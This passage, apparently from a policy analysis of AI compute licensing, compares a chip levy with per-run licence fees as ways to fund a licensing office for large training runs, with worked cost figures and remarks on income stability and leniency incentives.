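Only the levy brings in revenue. At $15 billion a year, it would collect enough in less than three days to cover the licensing office's budget, if the legislature chose to use the money for that.

Licence fees could also cover the cost. According to CBO, user fees already pay for some of the cost of inspecting people and cargo at customs, and CBP can spend a portion of them without a new appropriation. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million for a full application to approve a new drug.

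With 30 runs a year, a licence fee of $3.2 million per run would pay for the whole office. For the example buyer, the fee is about 0.1% of the cost of its chips, compared with 25% for the levy. The fee would be a larger share of costs for a developer near the threshold. A 90-day run on 30,000 rented H200s takes about 65 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the developer would pay $162 million for computing, and the fee would add 2%.

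Fees per run would make the office's income unstable. If the number of runs fell from 30 to 10, the fees would bring in $32 million, but the office would still cost $66 million. The office would have a reason to want more applications, and perhaps to be lenient with developers that might otherwise train abroad. A fixed annual charge on every company with a very large cluster would provide steadier income that didn't depend on whether the office granted or refused a licence.
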